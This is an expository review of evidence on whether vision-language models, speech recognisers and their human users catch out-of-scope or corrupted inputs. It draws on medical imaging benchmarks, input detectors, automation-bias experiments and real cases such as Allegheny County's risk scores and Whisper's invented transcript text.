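Radiographers check that an image shows the right part of the body, the right way up, before anyone makes a diagnosis. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can make similar checks. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine medical images, in which one image may be rotated, come from another type of scanner or show different anatomy. In 1,175 tasks one image is the odd one out, and in the other 705 all the images belong together. The researchers asked for answers in five formats, including multiple choice, yes or no and free text.

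The best of the 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for the human expert. It scored 75.3% when choosing a description of the odd image from a list but only 29.7% when describing it in its own words. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5-nano, a small version of a model from August 2025. Larger models from 2026 might do considerably better.

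False alarms were the more serious obstacle to using these models to screen inputs. The human expert correctly passed 95.7% of the consistent grids, while Google's MedGemma 1.5 passed 64.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 26.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.1% on grids with an odd image but gave a wrong answer on 73.7% of grids without one. If both figures are treated as the rate at which the model reports an odd image, they are almost equal, so a reviewer could learn practically nothing from such a report about whether the grid contained one. The comparison is approximate, because on grids with an odd image a model could report one and still lose the point by choosing the wrong image.

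Models often did better when an image showed the wrong anatomy or viewpoint. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.0% on the tasks that emphasised such mismatches, but 50.5% when it had to compare nine images instead of four. The researchers suggest that wrong anatomy is easier to detect because it changes how the whole image looks.

### Systems that can decline

Some tests reward abstention, but *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which compared AI models with radiologists on difficult diagnostic cases, scored only whether the diagnosis was right. Radiologists scored 83% and the best model about 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists at 45%.

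The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets a model answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model also rates its confidence from 0 to 4. With high confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a human. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

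The scoring rule determines how cautious a model ought to be. If p is the probability that an answer is right and s is the number of points at stake, answering earns on average

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

which is above zero whenever p is more than one half. A model that is 55% sure should therefore answer. Under the insurer's invented costs, an undetected error costs 20 times as much as a check, so the system should pass a form to the clerk whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. A model that followed the best strategy for RadLE 2.0 would be far too bold for the claims desk.

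RadLE 2.0 also tests difficult cases that the models are meant to handle. Recognising a hard diagnosis is a different task from recognising that an image is missing or belongs to another patient.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* addresses this second task. The 2026 paper argues that mirages follow from the models' training objective, and adds that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images. Its method trains a model on each question with the right image and with three wrong ones: a blank, another image of the right kind and an image of a different kind. The model learns to decline when the image is wrong. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unusable images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones were on wrong images of the right kind. The retrained models also declined to answer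 questions about some valid images.

### How semantic checks and detectors work

A company that can't retrain its model can put a separate check in front of it. For the insurer, a semantic check would start with a list of what the system supports, such as invoices for completed work and policies in which every printed clause is in force. Someone would then turn each condition into a test of the document's content, try the test on both ordinary documents and unsupported ones that closely resemble them, and set the software to stop when a document fails.

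Such a test can target something as specific as crossed-out text in a PDF. A PDF made directly from a word processor has no code for "crossed out", only letters and lines at certain positions on the page. Zhao and colleagues look for a thin line through the middle of the letters, since an underline runs along the bottom. They measure each letter separately because PDF software may group crossed-out and ordinary words together. On 27 test passages, their method found the strikethrough in 17, a leading PDF converter found it in 19, and plain-text extraction found it in none. The insurer could use a test like this to stop marked-up PDFs, but it would miss some.

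An out-of-distribution detector requires no list of things that might go wrong. It typically works as follows:

1. A model converts each training document into a long list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists.
2. When a new document arrives, the detector measures how far its numbers are from those of the nearest training documents.
3. The developers choose a cut-off, perhaps the distance that only 5% of known good documents exceed.
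4. The detector flags any document beyond the cut-off.

Such a detector might catch a holiday photograph uploaded as a policy, even if nobody had anticipated it. But it could also flag good invoices from a new scanner and pass the estimate for the ceiling.

The detector that Miah and colleagues built asks a narrower question, whether the picture has anything to do with the question about it. It first rejects blank images by measuring how much the pixels vary. It then uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP divides a picture into small patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. If the picture is relevant, this average should rise towards the later layers. The final score combines four measurements:

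score = 0.50 × overall similarity + 0.25 × late-layer similarity + 0.15 × rise from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope across layers

The system answers only if the score is above a cut-off. On its own, this method accepted 10% of the unusable images. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own classification of the image, lowered this to between 8% and 10% for all 14 models and improved overall accuracy. The layer-by-layer tracking seems to matter less than the design suggests, since the overall similarity alone sorted 82.1% of the images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the full score.

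Two methods also checked the answers for signs of trouble. The first asked a model the same question repeatedly and measured how much its answers varied, on the theory that a model without evidence should give inconsistent answers. It scored 0.606 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second reworded the question and compared the answers, and it scored 0.550. A model that has learned what a typical answer looks like can give that answer every time, with or without the right picture, so an insurer can't rely on repeated runs to expose a bad document.

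A single output may also mix supported and unsupported statements, as the form for the struck-out policy might if it gave the policyholder's name correctly and the cover wrongly. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks medical reports one statement at a time. The software finds the part of the image that a statement seems to describe, alters it and has the model write a new report. If the statement comes back unchanged, the model may not have based it on that part of the image. A true statement such as "no fracture" may also stay the same, so the software combines this clue with other measurements. A similar test that blurred the burst-pipes clause might well fail to catch the error in the form. The system reads the clause's printed words but misses the line through them, so blurring the clause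 could change the answer "covered" even though that answer is wrong.

### Why near misses are hardest to detect

All these detectors depend on a measurable difference between good and bad inputs. Miah and colleagues state the problem mathematically for a detector whose cut-off is halfway between the average scores of the two groups. Provided that extreme scores are rare, the error rate for each group is at most

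exp(−Δ² ÷ 8σ²)

where Δ is the gap between the averages and σ measures how widely the scores in each group spread. If the gap is four times the spread, the formula guarantees an error rate of no more than about 14%. If the gap only equals the spread, the limit rises to 88%, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

The researchers' basic detector scored 0.905 for images from a different collection but 0.740 for wrong images from the same one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one set of chest X-rays, it scored 0.497 for wrong images from the same set, no better than chance. A question about a patient's lungs fits almost any chest X-ray, so the similarity score gives little indication of whether the image is the right one. Similarly, "What is the total amount?" fits an estimate just as well as an invoice.

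The struck-out policy is even harder for this kind of detector to catch. It is the right document and contains the clause the question is about, so its relevance score should be high. Only a check designed to look for crossed-out text would have much chance of catching it.

Detectors also have a validated scope. When Miah and colleagues trained their combined detector without the chest X-ray set and then tested it on those X-rays, it accepted about a third of the unusable images. A detector that an insurer tuned on household policies might fail in a similar way when the firm starts selling motor insurance.

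An imperfect detector can still be worth having. The best combined version accepted about 9% of the unusable images and, judging from its other errors, rejected at most 21% of the valid ones. At those rates, it would flag 27 of the insurer's 30 out-of-scope documents and up to 202 of the 970 ordinary ones. Whether the clerk would check every flagged form is a separate question, but if so, checks and missed errors would cost about 567 in total, compared with 748 for accepting everything and 418 with perfect knowledge of which documents are out of scope.

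But most of the images the detector rejected in the experiment were easy to reject, such as black rectangles and pictures from another collection. The insurer's problem is with estimates and marked-up policies. If the detector did no better than chance on those, the same number of flags would bring the total to about 806, and the insurer would be better off without the detector.

In all of these experiments, researchers scored a system's output and nobody had to act on it. Some errors would probably have fooled no one. A driver who uploaded a photo of their own car and got back "BYR 3342" would notice the wrong licence plate immediately. A manager who knew a policy well might notice that the red requirements were missing from a summary, while a new colleague might not. Nobody can tell from the scores how many people would have been misled, or whether the clerk would have approved £4,180 for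 a ceiling that nobody had repaired.

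## Experiments on whether people notice a bad input or a wrong answer

We would have to show clerks such a form to learn whether they would approve £4,180 for an unrepaired ceiling. The closest experiments only partly do this. Some used unusual inputs on which a model performed badly, but the participants were online recruits pricing flats or comparing photographs. Others gave professionals wrong advice in their own line of work, but about ordinary inputs.

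Several things have to go right before a clerk catches the error in the struck-out policy. The clerk has to notice the pen stroke, realise that the system may have missed it, work out what the policy covers and change the form. Suppose that 80% of clerks notice the stroke, half of those realise what it means for the form, and 70% of those go on to correct it. The share of errors caught is then

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.28

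so almost three-quarters of the errors get through, although four clerks in five saw the ink. Most experiments record only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell where people went wrong.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a pricing formula. Each screen listed eight facts about a flat, including its floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Some could also read the formula, including the amount it added for each feature. Others saw only the prediction, and a comparison group saw neither.

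The participants practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. They then priced ten ordinary flats, followed by two odd ones, a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms and another with three. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both odd flats were too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who had the formula estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than those who didn't. They would have done better still by copying its predictions. But on the odd flats, they set higher prices than the comparison group. The two-bathroom flat was real and had a known sale price. People with the formula came closer to that price than the formula did, but not as close as people who had never seen a prediction, so they corrected only part of the error. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people start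 from the number in front of them and don't adjust far enough.

Participants who could read the formula did worse. For the three-bathroom flat, those who could see the $350,000 stayed closer to the prediction than those who couldn't. Their estimates for the two-bathroom flat were also less accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern, so New York's unusual prices did not cause it.

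These participants could see that the input was odd, because the screen showed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and most adults know that a one-bedroom flat rarely has three bathrooms. Those who could read the formula could also have worked out why it would fail. But the participants had just practised with the model on ten ordinary flats, and it had not yet made a glaring mistake. The researchers put the odd flats last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it go wrong. People who had recently dealt with other bad inputs might be warier.

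One weakness of the three-bathroom flat as a test is that the researchers invented it, so it has no true price. The argument that the prediction was too high is based on how the formula works and on the lower estimates of people who priced the flat without it.

Two later experiments help explain why people missed the error. In one, participants estimated every price before they heard about the formula, and those who then read it were better at correcting its mistakes than readers in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that looking at the flat first made the strange combination easier to notice. In the other, some participants saw extra text that pointed out the peculiar flats. With that text on the screen, people who could read the formula were no longer at a disadvantage. *Warnings and Endorsements* is also about this kind of help for people facing outliers.

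Both results suggest that people had overlooked the bathrooms because there was too much else to read. But the second result compares two groups who both had the formula, so it doesn't show that people who read the note priced the flat as well as people who never saw a prediction. If the insurer displayed the scanned policy together with a description of how the system fills in each field, the crowded screen might make the clerk less likely to notice the red ink, even though it would be in plain view.

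### Blurred crowds and look-alike animals

Some inputs are visibly bad because they are dark or out of focus. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, had 175 adults judge which of two photographs showed more people, and which of two similar animals, such as a leopard and a jaguar, appeared in a picture. Real image-recognition models supplied the recommendations. The researchers picked the questions by hand so that half of the recommendations were wrong, and half of the wrong ones involved something abnormal.

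"Abnormal" meant something different in each task. In the crowd task, one or both photographs were dark, blurry or damaged by artifacts. In the animal task, the picture could look fine, but the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities.

| Recommendation | Share rejected, crowds | Share rejected, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, nothing abnormal | 30.3% | 15.4% |
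| Wrong, something abnormal | 40.6% | 28.4% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation chose the right one. Participants rejected wrong recommendations more often when something was abnormal, but they still accepted about 59% of those about dark or blurry crowds. On the same set of crowd questions, counting clear and blurry pictures together, they got about 71% right without recommendations and about 35% right with a wrong recommendation.

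The experiment can't show whether people became suspicious of anything blurry or saw for themselves that the other crowd was bigger, because every question with a correct recommendation had an ordinary picture. Telling these explanations apart would require some blurry pictures with correct recommendations.

Participants in the crowd task could see the poor photographs, but they would take a dark picture as a warning only if they suspected that the model handles dark pictures badly. In the animal task, the low probabilities appeared only in a short video about the model's prediction. Some participants received only the recommendation and could not watch the video, but the 28.4% includes their answers. The pictures may therefore account for part of the difference between 15.4% and 28.4%.

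People who watched that video were more likely to accept the abnormal recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suresh and colleagues also tested everyone's knowledge of mathematics and machine learning. On the animal questions, participants with high mathematics scores rejected more of these recommendations after watching, and those with low scores rejected fewer. Most of these differences were too small to be conclusive, but they fit the idea that a low probability works as a warning only for people who know how to read it, while others may take a technical-looking video as a sign of quality.

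The crowd model had learned from one collection of photographs, and the researchers also tested it on pictures from others, including some from cameras around a square in Venice. Its accuracy on the four groups of crowd questions ranged from 72% to 93%, and another video gave the figure for the group being answered. Among participants who watched the video, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. A clerk who read that the claims system was 72% accurate on amended policies and 93% on invoices might likewise follow it equally often on both.

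On their own, participants got about 59% of the animal questions right, while the model's tested accuracy was at least 72%. Those who believed the stated figure therefore had good reason to follow the model's recommendations, and they could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions on which the model was wrong half the time. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to study a difficult picture.

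### Defendants younger than the training data

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately restricted their models' training data so that some cases would fall outside it, whereas the researchers who used the peculiar flats and blurry crowds did not select them on that basis. One simple model, trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. A second model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and its training data stopped at age 26. The third, trained only on online biographies of at least 281 characters, predicted a person's profession from their biography.

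The researchers then tested the models on familiar cases and on unfamiliar ones, which were younger defendants and shorter biographies. They had looked for ways to split familiar from unfamiliar cases that would reduce the models' accuracy the most. For each task, they recruited 1,296 people online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of people and models working separately.

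| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on the two tasks about defendants, so the AI's answers about younger defendants were of little use. In the pre-trial task, participants agreed with fewer of its wrong answers about young defendants than about older ones. Liu and colleagues took lower agreement in such cases to mean that people seemed to recognise where the AI was more likely to be wrong.

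But the details of the experiment make this doubtful. Three of the six groups of participants didn't see the AI's answers while they were judging, so "agreement" in these groups means only that the person and the AI happened to give the same answer. These groups also agreed with fewer wrong answers about young defendants, even though they had no advice to react to. A simpler explanation is that people judge a 22-year-old differently from a model trained without any defendants that age. In the reoffending task, the difference was statistically significant in three groups, two of which saw no AI answers. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people notice when a case falls outside a system's scope.

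With the biographies, the groups that saw the AI's answers accepted about as many wrong answers for short texts as for long ones. Overall, people agreed with the AI slightly more on short texts. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers are less sure about a short text, so they turn to the AI for help. This possibility is discouraging for a claims office, where a badly faded policy could confuse the software and also make it hard for the clerk to tell that anything is wrong with the form.

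Participants in the tasks about defendants could see each defendant's age. The basic display showed the defendant's details, coloured to mark which ones counted for or against, and the predicted answer. To treat an age of 22 as a warning, a participant would also have needed to know which ages the training data covered, because a 22-year-old defendant is not obviously unusual in the way that three bathrooms are. The repair firm's estimate is like the young defendant, since it is a perfectly normal document.

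Noticing the problem would not have been enough, because someone who rightly ignored the AI on young defendants would have had to rely on their own judgement, which was right 55.9% of the time. The clerk is better off, because a person who reads the policy carefully can usually find out whether a clause is still in force.

Some participants could also change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see what the AI then predicted. This did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants were still more likely than the others to call the AI's help useful. In the pre-trial task, they were also more likely to name age and type of offence among their main reasons, and less likely to name previous convictions, which predicted the outcome better.

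*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under what statisticians call "covariate shift", a common form of unfamiliar input in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. An insurer would face it if it began to receive more invoices from large building firms and fewer from plumbers. Each invoice would still have a correct amount due, but the system might find it less often.

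An estimate uploaded as an invoice has no amount due, so the clerk should send it back, rejecting the question of how much is due as well as the answer. Participants who priced flats, compared crowds or judged defendants had to give an answer of the expected kind, so their results can't show how many would have objected that the question made no sense.

### Doctors given wrong advice about ordinary scans

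Professionals have knowledge and experience that online recruits lack. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

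The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Their accuracy was about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, whichever label it carried. For the other doctors, the difference was about 38%. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulation, the radiologists followed advice even when they had a low opinion of its source.

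The researchers emphasized how much individual doctors differed. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the doctors who were not radiologists, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The researchers called doctors who got both wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical".

Two cases are very few for sorting people into types, and a short calculation shows how little the labels may mean. The radiologists' percentages imply that they resisted wrong advice about half the time. If every radiologist were equally likely to resist, and the two cases were independent, chance alone would produce

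0.50 × 0.50 = 25%

who resisted both times and another 25% who never did. The observed figures are only about three percentage points higher. For the other doctors, who resisted about 38% of the time, chance would produce 14% and 39%, again close to the real figures. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists resisted more often as a group. It is much weaker evidence that some doctors are reliably immune, and a manager who seeded two bad documents into each clerk's day would learn almost as little about any one clerk.

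All of these X-rays were ordinary inputs, so the doctors had no unsupported input to notice. The images did contain the evidence against the advice, but some of it took work to find. In one case, the doctors needed to adjust the contrast and magnify the image to see a hernia, a broken rib and a partly collapsed lung. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases with disease in parts of the chest that readers often overlook, such as the area behind the heart.

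In a similar experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These inputs were ordinary too, and although the radiologists could see the images, even the very experienced ones gave more wrong ratings than right ones when the suggestion was wrong.

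Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right and a large one when they were wrong. Consider what this would mean for the insurer if its clerks behaved like the radiologists, which nobody has established. Under the invented error rates used earlier, the system is right on 98% of supported documents. Inexperienced staff would then be right on

0.98 × 79.7% + 0.02 × 19.8% ≈ 78.5%

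and very experienced staff on about 81.6%, a gap of three percentage points. On out-of-scope documents, where the system is right only 40% of the time, the figures would be about 43.8% and 60.2%. An insurer that compared its clerks on ordinary work would see hardly any reason to pay for experience, although the gap on unsupported documents would be more than 16 points.

Neither experiment had the same doctors look at the same images without advice. The fall in accuracy compares right advice with wrong advice, so it includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own, for example, half of their 60-point fall would come from losing the help of right advice.

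Reader experiments may also exaggerate how often a wrong suggestion comes up in practice. A quarter of the advice in the chest X-ray experiment was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that appraises the mammography experiment, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of harm. The review also describes a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. At an earlier stage of the trial, the share of healthy women wrongly recalled had been the same in both groups. Any mistakes caused by bad suggestions were evidently too few to cancel the benefit. But an average would hide a high error rate on a small group of unusual images, just as the insurer's monthly accuracy figure hides the struck-out policies.

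### Counting overturned judgements

Rosbach and colleagues measured harm more directly by recording their pathologists' judgements before showing them the advice. Researchers use the term "negative consultation" for cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. The pathologists' rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine.

The experts could see the image each time, and again none of the inputs were unsupported. People also rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the overturned judgements may reflect ordinary variation as well as the AI's influence.

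At first sight, 7% seems hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment, in which accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers. Much depends on what the researchers divide by. Take an invented set of 100 cases in which the AI is wrong in 20. Suppose that a doctor working alone would have been right in 15 of those 20, and that the AI's advice overturns seven of the 15 correct judgements. All three of the following descriptions are then true:

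- The AI overturned a correct judgement in 7% of all cases.
- It did so in 35% of the cases where its advice was wrong.
- It did so in 47% of the cases where its advice was wrong and the doctor had been right.

A hospital can use the 7% to estimate overall harm if the AI is wrong about as often there as it was in the test. The last figure is more useful for out-of-scope inputs, where the system may be wrong most of the time. If the AI were wrong in 60 of 100 cases and the doctor deferred to it at the same rate, 21 judgements would be overturned instead of seven.

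Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision aids raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would have been wrong in 20% of cases would be wrong in about 25%. The effect is much smaller than in the mammography result, perhaps because the tasks and the faulty aids varied so much across the pooled studies.

Counting overturned judgements leaves out cases in which a person had no opinion to begin with, as is normally true of the clerk. An insurer that used this measure alone would therefore record no harm when the clerk approved the form for the struck-out policy.

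### Whether expertise protects people

The mammography and chest X-ray experiments suggest that experts resist wrong advice better. The pathology experiment is consistent with this, since more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Pathologists who had been confident in their estimates when they worked alone also depended less on it.

The wider evidence is less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Eleven of these looked at whether experts follow AI recommendations less often than novices. Four found that they did, and seven found no clear relationship. The studies also defined expertise differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training.

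An expert who follows advice less often may be rejecting good recommendations as well as bad ones. Only two of the studies reported that experts were less likely than novices to follow wrong recommendations. Jackson and colleagues found no study with the opposite result, but most of the studies compared overall performance, which combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Seventeen studies compared how much AI assistance improved the performance of experts and novices. Nine found similar gains, six found that novices gained more, and two found that experts gained more.

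Studies also conflict on whether experts show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies in which an AI makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Many found that people followed the AI over their own judgement, but others found little or no sign of this. Results conflicted even among studies that tested experts in their own field and gave the AI the same role. The survey attributes part of the confusion to researchers who describe their tasks poorly, leave out context or test the tasks on people who would never do the work.

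Ziadeh and Knoche add that experts have less need for explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. A clinician, for example, can choose a treatment from the patient's records. That would help explain why expertise protects people in some experiments and not in others, since it can help only when the raw data are available and the expert looks at them.

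In the claims office, experience could make up for ignorance of the software. A clerk who has handled policies for 20 years knows that a crossed-out clause no longer counts. If that clerk reads the policy, they can easily see that the form is wrong, even without knowing that the system misses pen strokes. But experience is of little use if the clerk sees only the form, because cover for burst pipes up to £10,000 is normal in a policy.

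Knowledge of how AI works is a different kind of expertise. In the experiment with crowds and animals, the 19 participants who scored highly on both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups. However, they did no better with recommendations and explanatory videos than without help, and the group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning who had to watch the videos, those good at mathematics did better, so general numeracy may matter as much as technical training.

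An insurer that wanted to send difficult documents to its most capable clerks would take a risk by relying on the clerks' ratings of their own ability. Suresh and colleagues had participants rate their own knowledge of machine learning before taking the test, and more of the low scorers called themselves experts than of the middle or high scorers.

Asking clerks how sure they are about a particular form has problems too. The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment were on average less confident in diagnoses that were wrong, so low confidence was some indication of an error. But the pathologists who felt most confident while using the AI also relied on it most. A clerk's confidence after reading the completed form may come partly from the form itself.

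## Cases and records from real use

Participants in an experiment usually know that they are in one, and their mistakes harm nobody. Cases from real work don't have these drawbacks, but they are harder to interpret. A case is direct evidence about how people handle out-of-scope inputs only if someone has documented three things:

- The input was corrupted or outside what the system supported.
- The output looked normal.
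- A person acted on it.

The Post Office prosecutions meet only the last two conditions, because the fault was in the accounting software, not in an unusual input. Of the cases in the table, only the first clearly meets all three conditions, and its results are mostly evidence against automation bias.

| Case | Unsupported or corrupted input? | Normal-looking output? | Did someone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
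| Child-welfare scores based on missing data | Yes | Yes | Yes, though staff often overrode wrong scores |
| Transcripts with invented sentences | Yes | Usually | Not documented |
| Scans with altered numbers | No, the documents were ordinary | Yes | Not documented |
| Driver assistance with an inattentive driver | The use was unsupported; the input may not have been | Partly, since the car gave alerts | Yes |
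| Notes written by AI scribes | Sometimes | Yes | No, these were test runs |
| Failures in chatbot conversations | Not recorded | Often | Not documented |

### Risk scores based on missing data

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave its screeners a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the children and adults involved. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

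For a time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. The tool could then score a family with a long history at the agency as if it had none. The result was still a number from 1 to 20, so it looked like any other score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not that score was correct.

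Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and in about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

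Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated these families about as often as families whose displayed score was correct. They investigated 57% of the cases the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Many of the wrongly labelled families may have been at fairly high risk anyway, so it isn't clear how many of these investigations the label caused.

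The screeners may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. Suppose a screener averages the displayed score with their own impression of the call. If a family's score should be 17 and the call suggests 17, but the tool displays 12, the average is 14.5. If another family's score is correctly displayed as 12 and the call also suggests 12, the average is 12. The screener would be more likely to investigate the first family, even without suspecting an error.

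Averaging makes one result hard to explain. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If they had been averaging, that share should have fallen with the displayed score. But most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, so probably few cases had errors that large. The result is also puzzling because the share of these high-risk cases investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. If the displayed score caused that increase, the rate shouldn't have risen for families with a low displayed score.

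The screeners had far more information than the insurer's clerk has. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They also had experience of making these decisions without a score, and the county didn't expect them to follow it every time. Much of the contrary information reached them in their normal work, so checking the score took little extra effort. A clerk might do equally well just after speaking to the broker about the crossed-out clause, but one who sees only the form has nothing to compare it with.

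De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether newer staff would do as well, because people who start work after the tool arrives may never learn to decide without it. The screeners also don't seem to have discovered the database fault. The researchers suggest that the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the data it was using, although a neat summary might instead have discouraged them from opening the records. Similarly, an insurer's clerks could correct many wrong forms without ever realising that the system is failing on a whole class of documents.

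De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland, whose sentencing recommendations sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. This suggests that people in real jobs may correct errors in one direction more than in the other. The insurer's clerks might query a payment that looks too large but let a missing boiler requirement pass.

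### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, converts speech into text. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it in the spring of 2023 to transcribe 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long. Around 40% came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, because its made-up text tended to differ between runs, and then reviewed the discrepancies by hand.

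Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained invented text. One speaker said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper got most of this right, then added a recipe that involved softened butter on the first run and egg wash on the second. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a false detail about a person or a link to a website. The true number of inventions was probably higher, because the method misses any that came out the same both times.

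Whisper produced invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for others (1.2%). On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper uses a language model to write the text. When the audio provides little evidence, the model produces text that is likely given its training.

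Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings with no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. Their results for the same version, large-v3, differ widely.

| Source of the figure | Audio | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of near-silence | Any words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | Any words | 97.0% |
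| Aparin and colleagues | A set of non-speech recordings | Invented text | 86.9% |
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* | Another non-speech set | Any text | 40.3% |

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report the 86.9% figure in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, and they reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites the 40.3% figure from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). These differences don't mean that Whisper got better or worse, because the researchers used different recordings and counted different things.

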